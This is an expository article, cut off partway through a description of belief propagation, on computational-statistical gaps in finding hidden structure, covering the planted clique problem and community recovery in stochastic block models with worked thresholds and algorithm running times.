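# When hidden structure is in the data but no fast algorithm can find it: computational-statistical gaps in interacting systems

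## What it means for structure to be findable in principle but not in practice

A computational-statistical gap is a range of conditions in which data contain enough information to reveal a hidden structure, but no known algorithm can find it in a reasonable time. Statisticians, computer scientists and physicists study these gaps in problems where an observer watches many interacting parts, such as people, proteins, neurons or computer programs, and tries to work out how they are organized. An exhaustive search would solve some of these problems, but even with a couple of hundred parts it could take longer than the age of the universe.

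The simplest hidden structure is a tightly linked group. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A Meta employee has the entire Facebook graph, whose vertices are users and whose edges are friendships. The employee must find a clique of 300 users, meaning a group who are all friends with one another. There are far too many sets of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

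A hidden structure can also be a division of the whole system into communities. *Community detection and stochastic block models* (Abbe, 2017) describes a real example using 1,222 blogs that covered the 2004 US elections. Algorithms sorted the blogs into two groups using only the hyperlinks between them. Adamic and Glance had separately recorded whether each blog leaned left or right, and the best algorithms matched their record for about 95% of the blogs.

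Sometimes the links themselves are hidden, unlike in the blog example, where only the political leanings were. An observer may see how people vote or which neurons fire, and want to know who influences whom. This is difficult in a different way, because two members who usually act alike may influence each other or may both be following someone else.

### Null and planted models

A search for structure can easily find something that isn't there. Moore (2017), in *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection*, shows a graph with 300 links placed at random, three at every vertex. A simple search divides it into two equal halves with only 38 links crossing between them, which looks like good evidence for two communities. Another run of the search finds a division with only 36 crossing links, but the two divisions differ on which vertices belong together about as often as they would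 by chance.

Researchers separate real structure from accidents of this kind by comparing two probability distributions. The null model describes data with no hidden structure, and the planted model describes the same kind of data with a structure inserted. For networks, the usual null model is the Erdős–Rényi random graph $G(n,p)$, which has $n$ vertices and links each pair with probability $p$, independently of the others. With 1,000 vertices and $p = 1/2$, generating the graph amounts to tossing a fair coin 499,500 times, once for each pair.

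One more step turns this into a planted model. Secretly choosing $k$ vertices and joining every pair gives a planted clique. In the stochastic block model, every vertex belongs to a hidden community, and the chance of a link between two vertices depends on their communities. In a natural null model for influence, every member acts independently. The planted model adds hidden links that make some members' actions depend on others'.

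The choice of null model affects how hard it is to detect hidden structure. Moore compares a network with communities against a random graph with the same average number of links, so counting links won't tell them apart. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) uses a null model that matches the network outside the hidden structure. A planted group can then raise the total number of links, and sometimes counting them is enough to detect it.

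### Detection and recovery

Detection means deciding whether data came from the null model or the planted model. A test can raise a false alarm on null data or miss the structure in planted data, and Choi and colleagues add the probabilities of these two errors. The sum is exactly 1 for a test that ignores the data and always reports a structure, because it never misses and always raises a false alarm. Strong detection requires the sum to approach 0 as the system grows, while weak detection requires only that it stay below 1 by some fixed margin.

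Recovery means finding the structure itself. Exact recovery means labelling every member correctly. The names of the communities don't matter, only who is grouped with whom. Weak recovery means doing better than guessing. With $q$ communities of equal size, guessing labels a fraction $1/q$ of the members correctly, and weak recovery must beat that by a fixed margin however large the network becomes. *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) also defines an intermediate standard, almost exact recovery, in which the share of mislabelled members shrinks to zero as the network grows.

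Exact recovery is often impossible. In a random network where the average member has five links, about 0.7% of members have none. In a population of a million, that is some 6,700 people about whom the network provides almost no information. Isolated members disappear only when the average number of links reaches roughly the natural logarithm of the population, which is about 14 for a million.

Detecting that a hidden group exists can be much easier than recovering its members. Suppose that each pair among 1,000 people know each other with probability 0.5, except in a hidden group of 200, where the probability is 0.6. The group adds about 1,990 links to the network, while chance variation in the total is only about 350, so counting all the links is enough to detect the group. But each member has only about 20 extra links, against a chance variation of about 16, so a person's link count is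 a poor guide to whether they belong. Researchers call this problem planted dense subgraph, and Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, describes parameter ranges where the best known fast algorithms can detect the group but cannot recover it.

### The two thresholds

Whether a task is feasible depends on the signal strength, meaning how far the planted model departs from the null. For a hidden group, the signal might be the group's size. For communities, it is the contrast between link probabilities within and between them. For influence, it is how strongly members affect one another, together with the number of observations.

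The statistical threshold is the signal strength above which some procedure, however slow, can find the structure. Below it, no amount of computing helps, because the data lack the necessary information. The computational threshold is the signal strength above which a fast algorithm, usually defined as one that runs in polynomial time, can find the structure. The computational-statistical gap is the range between the two thresholds. Each task has its own pair of thresholds, so detection and recovery in the same model may have different gaps.

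Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, call the three resulting regimes impossible, hard and easy. "Easy" is a technical term, and an algorithm that works in that regime may be very sophisticated. In the planted clique problem, the hard regime is wide. Consider a network of a million members where half of all pairs share a link. By the formulas Wein gives, a clique of about 40 is large enough to identify in principle, but the known fast algorithms need a size on the order of 1,000.

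The gap arises because a slow procedure can examine every candidate structure and keep the one that fits best. When there are few candidates, this search is fast and there is no gap. Choi and colleagues study networks in which every link carries a noisy measurement, and measurements on the hidden structure's links have a slightly shifted average. If the structure is a star, one member joined to all the others, there are only as many candidates as members, so a computer can quickly try them all. If it is a spanning tree, a set of links that connects everyone without forming a loop, averaging all the measurements does about as well as any procedure could. They do find gaps for cliques (groups in which every member is linked to every other), for several cliques at once, and for thickened paths and cycles. The conclusion that fast algorithms fail in these cases depends on a conjecture about what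 such algorithms can do.

### What counts as fast

There are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways to choose 10 members out of 100. A computer that checks a billion sets per second can check them all in just under five hours. With 20 members out of 200, there are about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ sets, and the same computer would need about 50 billion years. A computer a thousand times faster would still need about 50 million years.

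Computer scientists therefore classify algorithms by how running time grows with the size $n$ of the input. Polynomial time means a bound that is a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, where doubling the system multiplies the time by eight. Exponential time means growth like $2^n$, where a single extra member doubles it. Quasi-polynomial time lies in between, with an exponent that itself creeps upward, as in $n^{\log_2 n}$. At a billion steps per second, the times are roughly these:

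| Size of system | Polynomial, $n^3$ | Quasi-polynomial, $n^{\log_2 n}$ | Exponential, $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 4 seconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 5 hours | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 25 trillion years | more than $10^{284}$ years |

Exhaustive search for a planted clique takes quasi-polynomial time, since it only has to test sets of around $\log n$ vertices. Many other hard regimes seem to require more time, with the best known algorithms running in close to exponential time.

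An algorithm can run in polynomial time and still be useless in practice. Maleki and colleagues discuss sum-of-squares methods, a family of optimisation algorithms whose memory use grows like $n^d$, where $d$ is a setting that controls their strength. They quote an estimate that $n = 100$ and $d = 6$ would need roughly a petabyte of memory. The computational threshold is therefore an optimistic guide to what an observer with a real computer can do.

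### Worst cases and typical cases

Most of the established theory of computational difficulty concerns worst cases. As Merrill and Tsilivis recount in *Planted Clique as a Case Study for Statistical-Computational Gaps*, Richard Karp identified 21 problems in the early 1970s that are at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard and believe that every algorithm for them needs more than polynomial time on some inputs.

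That belief could be true even if nearly every input were easy. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, but Wein points out that fast algorithms can find a planted clique once it is large enough. Fortnow likewise notes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that current software often solves, or nearly solves, real instances of NP-complete problems (the hardest problems in NP), such as planning a travelling salesman's route.

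The NP-hard problem may also differ from the one the observer wants to solve. Dividing a network into equal halves with the fewest crossing links is NP-hard. But Moore's point about the 38-link and 36-link divisions is that a sociologist wants the true communities, and the division with the fewest crossing links may not match them.

A recent result shows how loosely the two kinds of difficulty are connected. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, requires time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm runs in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor, which is below exponential but far above polynomial. Some older lower bounds on the time needed to find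 cliques in arbitrary graphs assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support, though they may still be true. The conjectured thresholds for planted cliques and communities did not depend on it. Fortnow also expects little practical effect. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method behind existing solvers.

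The observer needs a theory of typical-case hardness, meaning difficulty on most inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) states that NP-hardness does not apply to these problems because an algorithm only has to work on most random inputs. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) notes that the older theory of average-case complexity does not help with these input distributions.

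Changing the distribution that the data are drawn from can move a threshold or remove a gap altogether. For example, if a planted clique always occupied the same vertices, a trivial program could print the answer without looking at the graph, which is why Wein insists that its location be random. Maleki and colleagues also warn that most work in the area assumes independent, uniform observations without outliers, and that real data often violate these assumptions.

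Wein argues that if an idealised model is hard, the real problem is probably hard too, since reality is presumably messier. I would accept that only if messiness is the sole difference between the real problem and the model.

Real data may also contain information that the model leaves out, such as users' home towns or posting times, and this can make a hidden group easier to find.

### Why nobody has proved a gap

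Nobody has proved that a computational-statistical gap holds against all polynomial-time algorithms, for planted clique or any of the other problems here, because such a proof would also show that P and NP differ, which is still an open question as of December 2026. P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves, and NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, checking that 300 Facebook users are all friends takes 44,850 look-ups, which a computer can do quickly. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could also find such a group whenever one existed, and there would be no hard regime.

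Even a proof that P and NP differ would establish only that some inputs are hard, and Wein notes that researchers have no tools for using such a result to prove hardness on typical inputs. Fortnow likewise allows that P and NP could differ while existing solvers work fine on the problems people care about.

When researchers call a regime hard, they mean that they have evidence, but not proof, that no fast algorithm works there. They may have proved that a particular family of algorithms fails, or they may have given a reduction, a proof that any fast algorithm for this problem would also solve another problem that researchers have long failed to solve quickly. New algorithms can still overturn the conclusion.

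### The observer's steps

An observer studying a real system first specifies a null model, a planted model and the task, because the thresholds are undefined without them. For a hidden group or a set of communities, the observer then compares the signal in the data with the known thresholds. If nobody has worked out the computational threshold for the model, the observer has to predict where fast algorithms stop working and decide how much to trust that prediction.

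When the links are hidden, the observer must reconstruct them from the members' behaviour, using either separate snapshots of the system or a record of how it changes over time. The observer must also consider whether the model suits the system, particularly if members choose their own links.

The next step is to check the result. A search may find nothing because there is no structure, because there is too little data, or because the algorithm is too weak for the signal. More data can help in the last two cases, since it can lift the signal above the computational threshold for a weak algorithm, but a better algorithm cannot supply missing information. The same steps apply when the interacting parts are AI agents and the observer wants to know which agents influence which others.

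## Finding a small hidden group in a network

Mark Jerrum (1992) and Luděk Kučera (1995) introduced the planted clique problem, the standard benchmark for computational-statistical gaps. In this problem, $k$ secretly chosen vertices of a random network are all linked to one another. In the usual version, each remaining pair of the network's $n$ vertices is linked with probability 1/2.

A network of a million people makes the sizes concrete. Each person in it has about half a million links, and $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000.

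### How large the clique must be

A random network contains cliques by accident. The observer can identify the planted clique only if it is larger than the accidental ones, so the statistical threshold depends on how large those get.

There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ vertices, and each choice contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. The probability that all those pairs share links is $2^{-k(k-1)/2}$, so the expected number of accidental cliques of size $k$ is

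$$E[N_k]=\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}.$$

For a million people, this number falls off a cliff between 33 and 34:

| Clique size $k$ | Expected number of accidental cliques |
|---|---|
| 10 | $8 \times 10^{39}$ |
| 20 | $3 \times 10^{44}$ |
| 30 | $4 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 33 | 130 |
| 34 | 0.0004 |
| 40 | $2 \times 10^{-43}$ |

The same formula gives the general threshold. Since $\binom{n}{k}$ is at most $n^k$, the expected number of accidental cliques of size $k$ is at most $2^{k(\log_2 n-(k-1)/2)}$, and the exponent is negative when $k$ exceeds $2\log_2 n+1$. The chance that at least one accidental clique exists is at most the expected number, so cliques much larger than $2\log_2 n$ almost never occur by accident. Mao (2025) proves this in *A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs* for every size above $(2+\varepsilon)\log_2 n$, where $\varepsilon$ is any fixed positive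 number.

For a million people, the usual estimate, $2\log_2 n$, is about 40. This is higher than the 34 in the table because the estimate uses $n^k$ as the number of groups of size $k$, and so counts each group once for every order in which its members could be listed. The gap grows only like $\log \log n$, so it shrinks relative to the estimate as the network grows.

Below the threshold, no test works, however long it runs. The best possible test uses the ratio of the observed network's probability under the planted model to its probability under the null model. For planted clique, this ratio equals the number of $k$-cliques in the network divided by the number expected by chance. Planting one 30-node clique among about $4 \times 10^{16}$ that occur by chance hardly changes the count. Mao proves that when $k$ is below $(2-\varepsilon)\log_2 n$, every test becomes no better than guessing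 as the network grows.

Recovery has the same threshold. Every $k$-clique in the network is equally likely to be the planted one, so an observer looking for a group of 33 would have to choose among about 130 candidates. With a group of 34, there is almost never a second candidate. The most likely source of confusion is an outsider who is linked to at least 33 of the 34 members and so could replace one of them, but the chance that such a person exists is about 0.2%.

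### Exhaustive search

An observer with unlimited time could test every set of 34 people. There are about $3 \times 10^{165}$ such sets, and a computer checking a billion per second would need around $10^{149}$ years. In general there are at most $n^k$ sets to test, so with $k$ near $2\log_2 n$ the running time is $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is quasi-polynomial.

The observer can reduce the work by guessing only 25 of the members. If all 25 are members, each outsider links to all of them with probability $2^{-25}$, so the expected number of such outsiders among the million is only 0.03. The people who link to all 25 are therefore almost always just the remaining members. But there are still about $6 \times 10^{124}$ sets of 25 to try. The running time stays quasi-polynomial because the number of guessed members must be slightly more than $\log_2 n$.

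For arbitrary networks, the now-refuted exponential time hypothesis implied that no method could do much better. Computational Complexity explains that it ruled out finding a clique of size $k$ in time $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$ for any function $f$.

### Picking the people with the most links

Fast methods need a larger clique. The simplest one uses the fact that members of the clique have extra links.

An outsider has about 500,000 links on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$, or 500. A member of a clique of 1,000 is linked to all 999 other members, while an outsider is linked to about half of the clique. Membership therefore adds about 500 links, which is one standard deviation. For a clique of size $k$, membership adds about $k/2$ links, or $k/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations.

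A difference of one standard deviation in the number of links is far too small to identify members, because about 158,000 outsiders have more links than the average member. If the observer picks the 1,000 people with the most links, only about 18 of them will be members.

A shift of this size is enough only for weak detection, although Merrill and Tsilivis treat it as enough to detect that a clique exists. A clique of 1,000 adds about 250,000 links, while the standard deviation of the total is about 354,000. A test with its threshold halfway between the expected totals with and without the clique has two error probabilities that add up to about 0.72. With a clique of 3,000, the shift is more than six standard deviations, and the same test is almost never wrong.

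Recovery is harder. Kučera observed that the $k$ vertices with the most links are exactly the clique once $k$ is at least $C\sqrt{n\log n}$, for some constant $C$. This requires every member to have more links than every outsider. Among a million outsiders, the highest count is typically nearly five standard deviations above average, and among several thousand members, the lowest is nearly four below the members' own average. The clique therefore needs close to 9,000 members. These deviations grow slowly with the size of the network, which accounts for the logarithm in the bound. The method takes time of order $n^2$, about as long as reading the network.

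### Eigenvectors

Counting a person's links gives every link the same weight. But a link to someone who probably belongs to the clique is better evidence of membership than a link to someone who probably doesn't, and eigenvector methods give it more weight.

An $n \times n$ matrix can represent the network, with an entry of $+1$ for each pair of people who share a link and $-1$ for each pair who don't. If each person also has a weight, we can multiply each entry by the weights of its two people and add up the results over the whole matrix. The leading eigenvector is the set of weights that makes this total as large as possible, given that their squares add up to 1, and the leading eigenvalue is that largest total.

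Putting equal weight on the members of a planted clique, and none on anyone else, gives a total of $k-1$. In a purely random network, the best weights reach about $2\sqrt{n}$ from chance patterns, or 2,000 for a million people. A clique of more than 2,000 exceeds that on its own. Smaller cliques can too, because the best weights combine the clique with chance patterns that raise the total. With 1,500 members, the highest total, which is the leading eigenvalue, is about 2,170. When $k$ falls to $\sqrt{n}$, the leading eigenvalue is no larger than in a random network.

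Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov turned this idea into a recovery algorithm in 1998. They used the ordinary adjacency matrix, with 1 for a link and 0 for no link, and took its second eigenvector because the first mostly reflects the overall density of links. Their algorithm lists the $k$ people with the largest entries, ignoring signs, and then keeps everyone in the network who has links to at least three quarters of the list. Most people on the list belong to the clique, so clique members pass this check, while an outsider has links to only about half the list.

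The algorithm provably works for $k \ge 10\sqrt{n}$, in time of order $n^3$. In a network of a million people, that means a hidden group of at least 10,000, which is no improvement on picking the people with the most links. The algorithm does better in larger networks because its minimum group size doesn't include the factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ that picking by links requires.

Other methods can also find hidden groups whose size is of order $\sqrt{n}$. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, list several, including convex optimisation, a form of gradient descent and a method that prunes the network step by step. One simple combinatorial algorithm needs a group of only $1.26\sqrt{n}$ members and runs in time of order $n^2$.

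### Message passing

Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari (2015) found hidden cliques smaller than $\sqrt{n}$ with a form of belief propagation, a method that also finds communities. The algorithm estimates how likely each person is to belong to the clique, then updates these estimates in every round using the links between people and the previous round's estimates for everyone else.

A naive version would count some evidence twice. If Ann's estimate raises Bob's, and Bob's then raises Ann's, both increase with no new information. The algorithm therefore updates Bob's estimate using a separate estimate of Ann's membership that leaves out Bob's contribution.

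Deshpande and Montanari's algorithm finds cliques as small as $\sqrt{n/e}$, or about $0.61\sqrt{n}$, in time $O(n^2\log n)$. This is nearly linear in the size of the input, which consists of about $n^2/2$ pairs. In a network of a million people, the smallest clique the algorithm finds has 607 members, whose link counts are only 0.6 standard deviations above average. Deshpande and Montanari asked whether $\sqrt{n/e}$ was a limit for all fast algorithms or only for theirs.

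### Guessing a few members first

Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov also showed how to make any such method stronger by using more time. Suppose the clique has 500 members, too few for message passing. The observer picks one person and discards everyone not linked to them. If that person is a member, the other 499 members all remain, but about half the outsiders are removed. Message passing needs only about 429 members in a network of 500,000, so it now succeeds.

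The observer doesn't know who belongs to the group, but one person in 2,000 does, so several thousand random picks are very likely to include a member. The observer can easily rule out wrong picks by checking whether the resulting group is a clique of 500.

Each correctly guessed member halves the network and so reduces the size of the smallest clique the method can find by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Guessing each additional member at random also multiplies the running time by about $\sqrt{n}$. Exhaustive search is the extreme case, guessing so many members that no outsiders remain.

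For a clique of $0.5\sqrt{n}$ vertices, the original 1998 analysis gave a running time of order $n^{15}$. Kunisky and Mao calculate that combining random guesses with message passing reduces this to about $n^{2.5}$.

Random guessing works only if the algorithm may use randomness or the clique's location is random. Otherwise, the algorithm needs a fixed list of guesses that includes a correct one wherever the clique is. For example, to find a clique of 500 among a million people by guessing two members at a time, it can divide the people into 499 blocks and try every pair within each block. At least two of the 500 members must share a block, so at least one of these pairs is correct. The list has about a billion pairs, whereas random guessing would need about four million attempts on average.

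### Counting signed patterns

Kunisky and Mao published a stronger method in September 2026. It uses the same $+1$ and $-1$ for each pair, but looks at small patterns of several people at once.

A test based on triangles, for example, multiplies the three signs among every three people and adds up the products over the whole network. In a random network, each product is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so the total averages zero. Every product inside a clique is $+1$, so a clique of 1,000 in a network of a million adds about 166 million to the total. The total varies by about 408 million by chance, so triangles alone are not enough to detect the clique.

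The method gains its strength by adding up a great many patterns. The totals for different patterns are uncorrelated in a random network, so their chance variations partly cancel, while the contributions from the clique all point the same way. Suppose there are $M$ patterns on $v$ labelled vertices, counting every relabelling of a pattern separately, and let $k=\lambda\sqrt{n}$. The squared ratio of the clique's contribution to the null standard deviation is then approximately

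$$\frac{M}{v!}\,\lambda^{2v}.$$

If $M$ grows like $c^v v!$ for some constant $c$, the ratio behaves like $(c\lambda^2)^v$, so it grows with the size of the pattern when $\lambda > 1/\sqrt{c}$ and shrinks when $\lambda < 1/\sqrt{c}$. Kunisky and Mao prove that above this threshold the variation in the planted network also stays small enough, provided that every pattern is connected.

Trees, which are connected patterns without loops, have $c=e$. This gives $1/\sqrt{e}$, about 0.61, which is exactly the limit for message passing. Specialists had long understood message passing as a way of counting signed trees, which explains the match. With a clique of 700, each extra vertex in the trees multiplies the squared ratio by about 1.33. With a clique of 600, the factor is 0.98, so larger trees make the ratio worse.

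Kunisky and Mao do better by allowing patterns with loops that stay close to trees, as measured by treewidth. A tree has treewidth 1, a single loop has treewidth 2, and a clique of $r$ vertices has treewidth $r-1$. There are many more patterns of treewidth at most 2 than trees, with $c \approx 9.07$, and using them lowers the limit to $0.332\sqrt{n}$.

Adding up the patterns quickly is difficult because there are about $n^v$ ways to place a pattern of $v$ vertices in the network, and $v$ has to grow with $n$. The algorithm gives each person one of $v$ colours at random and counts only placements in which all the colours differ. It can then build large patterns from smaller pieces and track only which colours each piece has used, since two people with different colours can't be the same person. Repeating this with many random colourings gives a good estimate of the full total. For patterns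 of treewidth $t$, the running time is about $n^{t+1}$.

Matrix multiplication speeds this up further. With treewidth 2, the algorithm stores a subtotal for each pair of people and joins two pieces by summing over a third person they share. This is the same calculation as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, so the time falls from about $n^3$ to $n^\omega$, where $\omega$ is the exponent of the fastest possible matrix multiplication. Kunisky and Mao also use matrix multiplication to count trees for many guessed sets of members at once, whereas the 1998 method tried them one by one.

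### The price of finding smaller cliques

Kunisky and Mao used the best bound on $\omega$ at the time, about 2.371. Two weeks later, OpenAI released an algorithm that multiplies matrices in time $n^{2.25+\varepsilon}$, with a computer-checked proof, as Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More*. Shpilka (2026) then gave an explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

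The table shows the exponent of the running time for randomised algorithms, so 2.5 means a time of about $n^{2.5}$. The column for $\omega=9/4$ comes from putting the new value into Kunisky and Mao's formulas. The last column assumes a billion steps per second and uses the best exponent in the row.

| Clique size divided by $\sqrt{n}$ | Members, for a million people | Earlier methods | Kunisky and Mao | With $\omega=9/4$ | Time for a million people |
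|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 607 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 17 minutes |
| 0.429 | 429 | 2.50 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 30 minutes |
| 0.332 | 332 | 3.00 | 2.37 | 2.25 | 9 hours |
| 0.303 | 303 | 3.00 | 2.37 | 2.25 | 9 hours |
| 0.215 | 215 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 2.75 | 1 year |
| 0.152 | 152 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 1,000 years |
| 0.107 | 107 | 4.50 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 670,000 years |
| 0.076 | 76 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 500 million years |

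These times are only illustrations, because they leave out constant factors, which can be enormous in fast matrix multiplication, and the theorems apply only as $n$ grows without limit. For example, the proof for signed patterns allows patterns of at most $\log_2 n/(5\log_2\log_2 n)$ vertices. For a million people, that is less than one vertex. The limit reaches two vertices, the fewest that can form a link, only when the network has about $5 \times 10^{17}$ people. The method may work on much smaller networks, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

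The new value of $\omega$ also affects Deshpande and Montanari's question. Kunisky and Mao pointed out that if $\omega$ were 2, as many researchers believed, their method would find cliques of $0.332\sqrt{n}$ in nearly linear time, and $\sqrt{n/e}$ would have no special computational meaning. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's release, on 24 November 2026, of a proof that $\omega$ is exactly $9/4$. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) records an independent rebuild of the computer-checked proof. Kunisky and Mao's method therefore can't reach $0.332\sqrt{n}$ in nearly linear time, and whether another method can get below $\sqrt{n/e}$ is again open.

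For cliques much larger than $\sqrt{n}$, an algorithm doesn't need to read the whole network. *Low-Degree Phase Transitions for Detecting a Planted Clique in Sublinear Time* studies algorithms that look at only some of the pairs. Suppose that 100,000 of the million people form a clique. A random sample of 1,000 people has about half a million pairs, out of 500 billion in the whole network. It will contain about 100 clique members, more than three times the square root of the sample size, so the leading eigenvalue of the sample's matrix is enough to detect the clique.

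### Why more time does not beat the order √n

In every row of the table, the clique's size is a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{n}$. A longer running time reduces the multiple, but if the running time is a fixed power of $n$, the multiple does not shrink towards zero as the network grows.

When the observer finds a clique of size $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ by guessing members, Kunisky and Mao's exponent for the running time is at most $\log_2(1/\lambda)+0.978$ for small $\lambda$. Halving the clique therefore adds 1 to this bound and multiplies the time by about $n$. A clique of size $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ has $\lambda=n^{-\varepsilon}$, which is $\varepsilon\log_2 n$ halvings below $\lambda=1$. The running time would then be about $n^{\varepsilon\log_2 n}$, which is quasi-polynomial, like that of exhaustive search.

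Signed patterns have a similar limitation. For any fixed treewidth $t$, the constant $c$ is at most $e\,t\,2^t$, so the limit $1/\sqrt{c}$ stays above zero. Lowering it toward zero requires increasing $t$, which also increases the exponent $t+1$. Kunisky and Mao prove that totals over richer families of patterns would reveal cliques far below $\sqrt{n}$, so the network does contain the information. An extreme example is the number of cliques slightly larger than $2\log_2 n$, which is almost always zero in a random network. But nobody knows how to compute these totals in polynomial time.

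A single network can't show the difference between needing a clique that is a smaller multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ and needing one of a smaller order. When the network grows from a million people to a trillion, the statistical threshold rises only from about 40 to about 80, but $\sqrt{n}$ rises from 1,000 to a million. According to the table, an algorithm limited to $n^{2.25}$ steps can find a clique of 303 in the smaller network but needs one of 303,000 in the larger.

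The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find or detect cliques of size $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. Nobody had found such an algorithm by September 2026, when Kunisky and Mao reviewed the known methods. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems the following month, but none of the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results listed in Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*, is about planted clique. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, proved that if a fast algorithm can find these cliques with even a small but non-negligible probability, then some fast algorithm can find them almost every time.

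## Recovering communities from who is linked to whom

A planted clique is a single group in a network where everyone has a very large number of links. In many real networks, each person has only a handful of links, and everyone belongs to some group. Paul Holland, Kathryn Laskey and Samuel Leinhardt introduced the standard model of such networks, the stochastic block model, in 1983.

### The model and its threshold

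The model gives each of $n$ people one of $q$ community labels at random. It then links each pair independently, with probability $a/n$ if the two people share a community and $b/n$ if they don't. Because $a$ and $b$ stay fixed while $n$ grows, the average number of links per person stays fixed too. Two numbers summarise the model:

$$d=\frac{a}{q}+\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{q}\Bigr)b,\qquad \lambda=\frac{a-b}{qd}.$$

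The first, $d$, is the average number of links per person. The second, $\lambda$, measures how much a link reveals about labels. When $a>b$, each neighbour in effect copies the person's label with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise draws a label at random. When $b>a$, $\lambda$ is negative and links tend to join different communities. *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* (Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of predators in a food web, which form a group because they eat similar prey, not because they eat each other.

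In a network this sparse, some people have no links at all, so the realistic goal is weak recovery. For any fixed number of communities, fast algorithms achieve it when

$$(a-b)^2>q\,\bigl(a+(q-1)b\bigr),$$

which is the same condition as $d\lambda^2>1$. The boundary, $d\lambda^2=1$, is the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum found it in 1966 while studying branching populations with several types of individual.

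For two communities with $a=5$ and $b=1$, the left side of the condition is 16 and the right side is 12, so the communities are recoverable. With $a=4$ and $b=1$, the left side is 9 and the right side is 10, and no algorithm can do better than guessing, however long it runs. Yet the two networks look similar. The average person has 3 links in the first and 2.5 in the second, and the share of neighbours from a person's own community falls only from 83% to 80%.

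A common benchmark for community detection algorithms has four equal groups and 16 links per person, so a person with no preference would have four links inside their own group. Decelle and colleagues calculated that no efficient algorithm beats guessing until the average person has more than seven links inside their own group. This threshold surprised researchers who tested such algorithms. They had generally expected that anything above four would be enough in a large network, and blamed the algorithm when it failed.

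### Why the signal must outgrow the noise

About $d$ people are one step away from a given person, $d^2$ are two steps away and $d^r$ are $r$ steps away. Short loops are rare in a large sparse network, so this neighbourhood is almost always a tree.

Suppose there are two communities, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and we know the labels of everyone exactly $r$ steps away from the person at the centre. The natural way to guess the centre's label is to add up these known labels. Each one reflects the centre's label with strength $\lambda^r$, because the label has to be copied across $r$ links. The sum therefore leans towards the centre's label by $(d\lambda)^r$ on average.

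Every generation also adds fresh randomness. Generation $j$ has about $d^j$ people, who add a variance of about $d^j$, while the squared signal at that distance is $(d\lambda)^{2j}$. Dividing one by the other and adding up the generations gives

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{signal}^2}=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{(d\lambda^2)^j}.$$

If $d\lambda^2>1$, the sum stays bounded however large $r$ is. If $d\lambda^2\le 1$, it grows without limit and the noise drowns the signal. The square roots of these sums, which compare the noise's standard deviation with the signal, are:

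| Steps from the centre | Noise divided by signal, $a=5$, $b=1$ | Noise divided by signal, $a=4$, $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 44 |

A ratio of 1.7 is poor but usable. Under a normal approximation, the sign of the sum matches the centre's label about 70% of the time.

A real observer sees only the links, not the distant labels, which makes the lower limit stronger. If even the exact labels of everyone far away carry no information about the centre, the links alone can't carry any either. Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*, proved that impossibility on the tree implies impossibility in the block model for any fixed number of communities. For two communities, no method of using the distant labels works below the threshold, so recovery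 is impossible there.

Above the threshold, an algorithm still has to get started without any labels.

### Belief propagation

Decelle and colleagues proposed belief propagation, a close relative of the message passing that finds planted cliques. Every link carries two messages, one in each direction. With two communities, the message from Ann to Bob is the estimated probability that Ann belongs to the first community, calculated as if Bob weren't in the network. The algorithm works as follows:

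1. Set every message to a random value, for example one close to 50%.
2. To update Ann's message to Bob, take the messages that Ann receives from all her other neighbours. A neighbour who belongs to the first community with probability $p$ multiplies the odds that Ann does by
$$\frac{ap+b(1-p)}{bp+a(1-p)}.$$
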